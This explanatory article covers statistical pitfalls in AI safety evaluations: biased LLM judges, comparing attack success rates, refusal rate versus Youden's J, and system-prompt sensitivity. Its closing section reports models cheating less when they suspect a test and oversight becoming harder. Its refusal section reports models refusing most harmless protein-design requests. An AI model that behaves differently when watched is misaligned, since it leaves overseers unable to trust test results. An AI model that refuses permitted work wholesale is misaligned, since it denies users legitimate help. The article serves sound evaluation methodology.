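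Arawjo has adapted prediction-powered inference to common significance tests, including the signed-rank and Friedman tests, and uses 860 student essays on four topics to show why the adapted tests are needed. Six judge models scored the essays, and their average agreed fairly well with human raters. Cohen's kappa, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A Kruskal-Wallis test on the raw judge scores found a clear difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but human scores for all 860 essays showed none (p = 0.47). The corrected test, which used human labels for 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, gave p = 0.31.

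Subtracting the judge's average error and then running an ordinary test would not be enough, because the test would treat all 860 adjusted scores as if people had given them and leave out the uncertainty in an adjustment based on 120 labels.

A judge that agrees closely with humans can still produce false positives. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scales, raw judge scores produced the most false positives when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that such a judge makes few random errors, so little noise obscures a small but consistent bias.

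The correction depends on choosing the labelled responses at random. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per model, on the same prompts for every model in a paired design, and none that the researcher used to tune the judge. The gain from adding a judge's scores can be modest:

Effective number of human labels = labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels/total)]

Here ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores. If people label 100 of 1,000 responses and ρ² is 0.4, adding the judge's scores for all 1,000 makes the result about as precise as 156 human labels alone would.

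### Judges that make the same mistakes

Many studies use a panel of judges, as *SHARP* did. If three judges each misjudge 10% of responses, the majority is wrong about 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always err together. The six judges in the essay example each came from a different company, and their average was still misleading.

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for shared errors among 18 models from six families. For each pair, they estimated how often both models should fail a question, given how many of the other models failed it, and counted the joint failures above that estimate. They gave more weight to joint failures on easy questions, since difficulty does not explain them. They also measured how often two models chose the same wrong option.

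Both measures correlated at about 0.5 with a judge's tendency to accept wrong answers from the other model, and at about 0.45 on a separate set of mathematics problems. A panel was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote when it gave less weight to judges that resembled one another or the model under test. These results come from exam questions with known answers, and shared errors about what counts as harmful could be more or less common.

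A finding can even reverse when the judge changes. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small open models judge chatbots' answers to simulated mental-health patients. One item was whether the answer advised the patient to seek medical care. OLMo's judgments showed one chatbot giving this advice significantly more often when the patient's question had little detail than when it was detailed, while Qwen's judgments of the same chatbot showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

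The judges' average kappa was only 0.118. On whether an answer suggested tests or a specialist, Llama and OLMo agreed 97.6% of the time, yet their kappa was zero, because both marked nearly every answer "no" and they disagreed on which few deserved a "yes". Risk studies have the same problem when most responses are harmless, so a high percentage of agreement is weak evidence that the judges can recognise the harmful ones. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree. Stronger judges may agree more than these three did, but the essay example shows that judges who agree can still share a bias.

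### When can success rates be compared?

Safety testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that they got a model to comply with. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing these rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

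Differences in counting rules violate the first condition. If a model has a 1% chance of complying on each try, its success rate is 1% when only one try counts, but about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) when any success in 50 independent tries counts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. For the first method, software generated the score from the response most likely to count as a success among 392 responses to each request, while the second method had only one response per request. A significance test would detect the difference in scores, but it could not show which method was more effective.

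Every model must be scored by the same rule, but the choice of rule can still change the ranking. Suppose one model complies 10% of the time on every request, and another always complies with a tenth of the requests and never with the rest. Both score 10% on a single try. If each request gets 50 tries and one compliance is enough to count, the first scores 99.5% and the second still scores 10%. The single-try rate is suited to questions about ordinary users, and the 50-try rate to questions about a persistent attacker.

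Sampling settings can also change the result. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models, the success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

The second condition, valid measurement, can fail because of the prompts. One widely used set includes ten requests that supposedly break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that complying with one would clearly break the rules, while seven are borderline and two are clearly allowed. If answering a harmless question counts as a failure, a more helpful model will look more dangerous.

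The comparison can also fail because of the judge, even one that is equally accurate for every model. In an example from the same paper, two systems each comply half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured compliance rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and flags 16% of its safe ones, but catches 90% and flags 30% for the second. A similar problem has occurred in practice. An earlier study reported that its judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Researchers therefore need to report the judge's detection and false-alarm rates separately for each model.

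### Refusing often and refusing the right requests

Weidener and colleagues argue that a refusal rate can be accurate and still be the wrong measure of safety. Using the protein-design requests in *RefusalBench*, they calculated Youden's J for each model by taking the share of requests it refused in the most dangerous group and subtracting the share of harmless requests it refused.

| Model | Refused overall | Harmless requests refused | Most dangerous group refused | J |
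|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |

Kimi refused most often of the 19 models, but it barely distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones. Grok ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J. The gap between their refusal rates is far too large to be due to chance, but it does not show that Kimi is better at recognising danger.

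J has its own weaknesses. It treats wrongly refusing a harmless request as being as bad as answering a dangerous one. Grok gave full or partial help with 18% of the requests in the most dangerous group, and the Claude models helped with none, so someone worried mainly about misuse could reasonably prefer Opus 4.6. Even the requests in that group describe legitimate research, and it is debatable whether a model should refuse them.

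The choice of dangerous requests also matters. When Weidener and colleagues replaced theirs with 15 requests that any safe model should refuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rose from 0.132 to 0.922 and GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 0.379 to 0.064, while Grok stayed first.

Refusal rates also don't measure how much a model helps when it doesn't refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 refused similar shares of the most dangerous group of requests, 17% and 14%. But Gemini fully complied with only 16% of the group and gave partial answers to most of the rest, while MiniMax fully complied with 65%.

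### Wording, settings and suspicion of a test

Most comparisons use one system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of their requests with five models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of the other three varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. The ranking of the providers did not change, but a different system prompt could easily reverse a significant difference between models with closer refusal rates.

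The wording of the user's message also affects the results. In the study of mental-health answers, the judges' ratings varied more with the patient's writing style than with gender or race. A researcher can check for such effects by testing every model under several system prompts and writing styles and comparing the models within each combination. A claim about system prompts in general would require testing many more than four.

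Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and some do so more than others. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic figures indicating that such suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding a line that said the task measured behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The line doubled the gap between the two models, from 23 to 46 points, so a difference found in testing may not hold in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so checking may also become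 harder.
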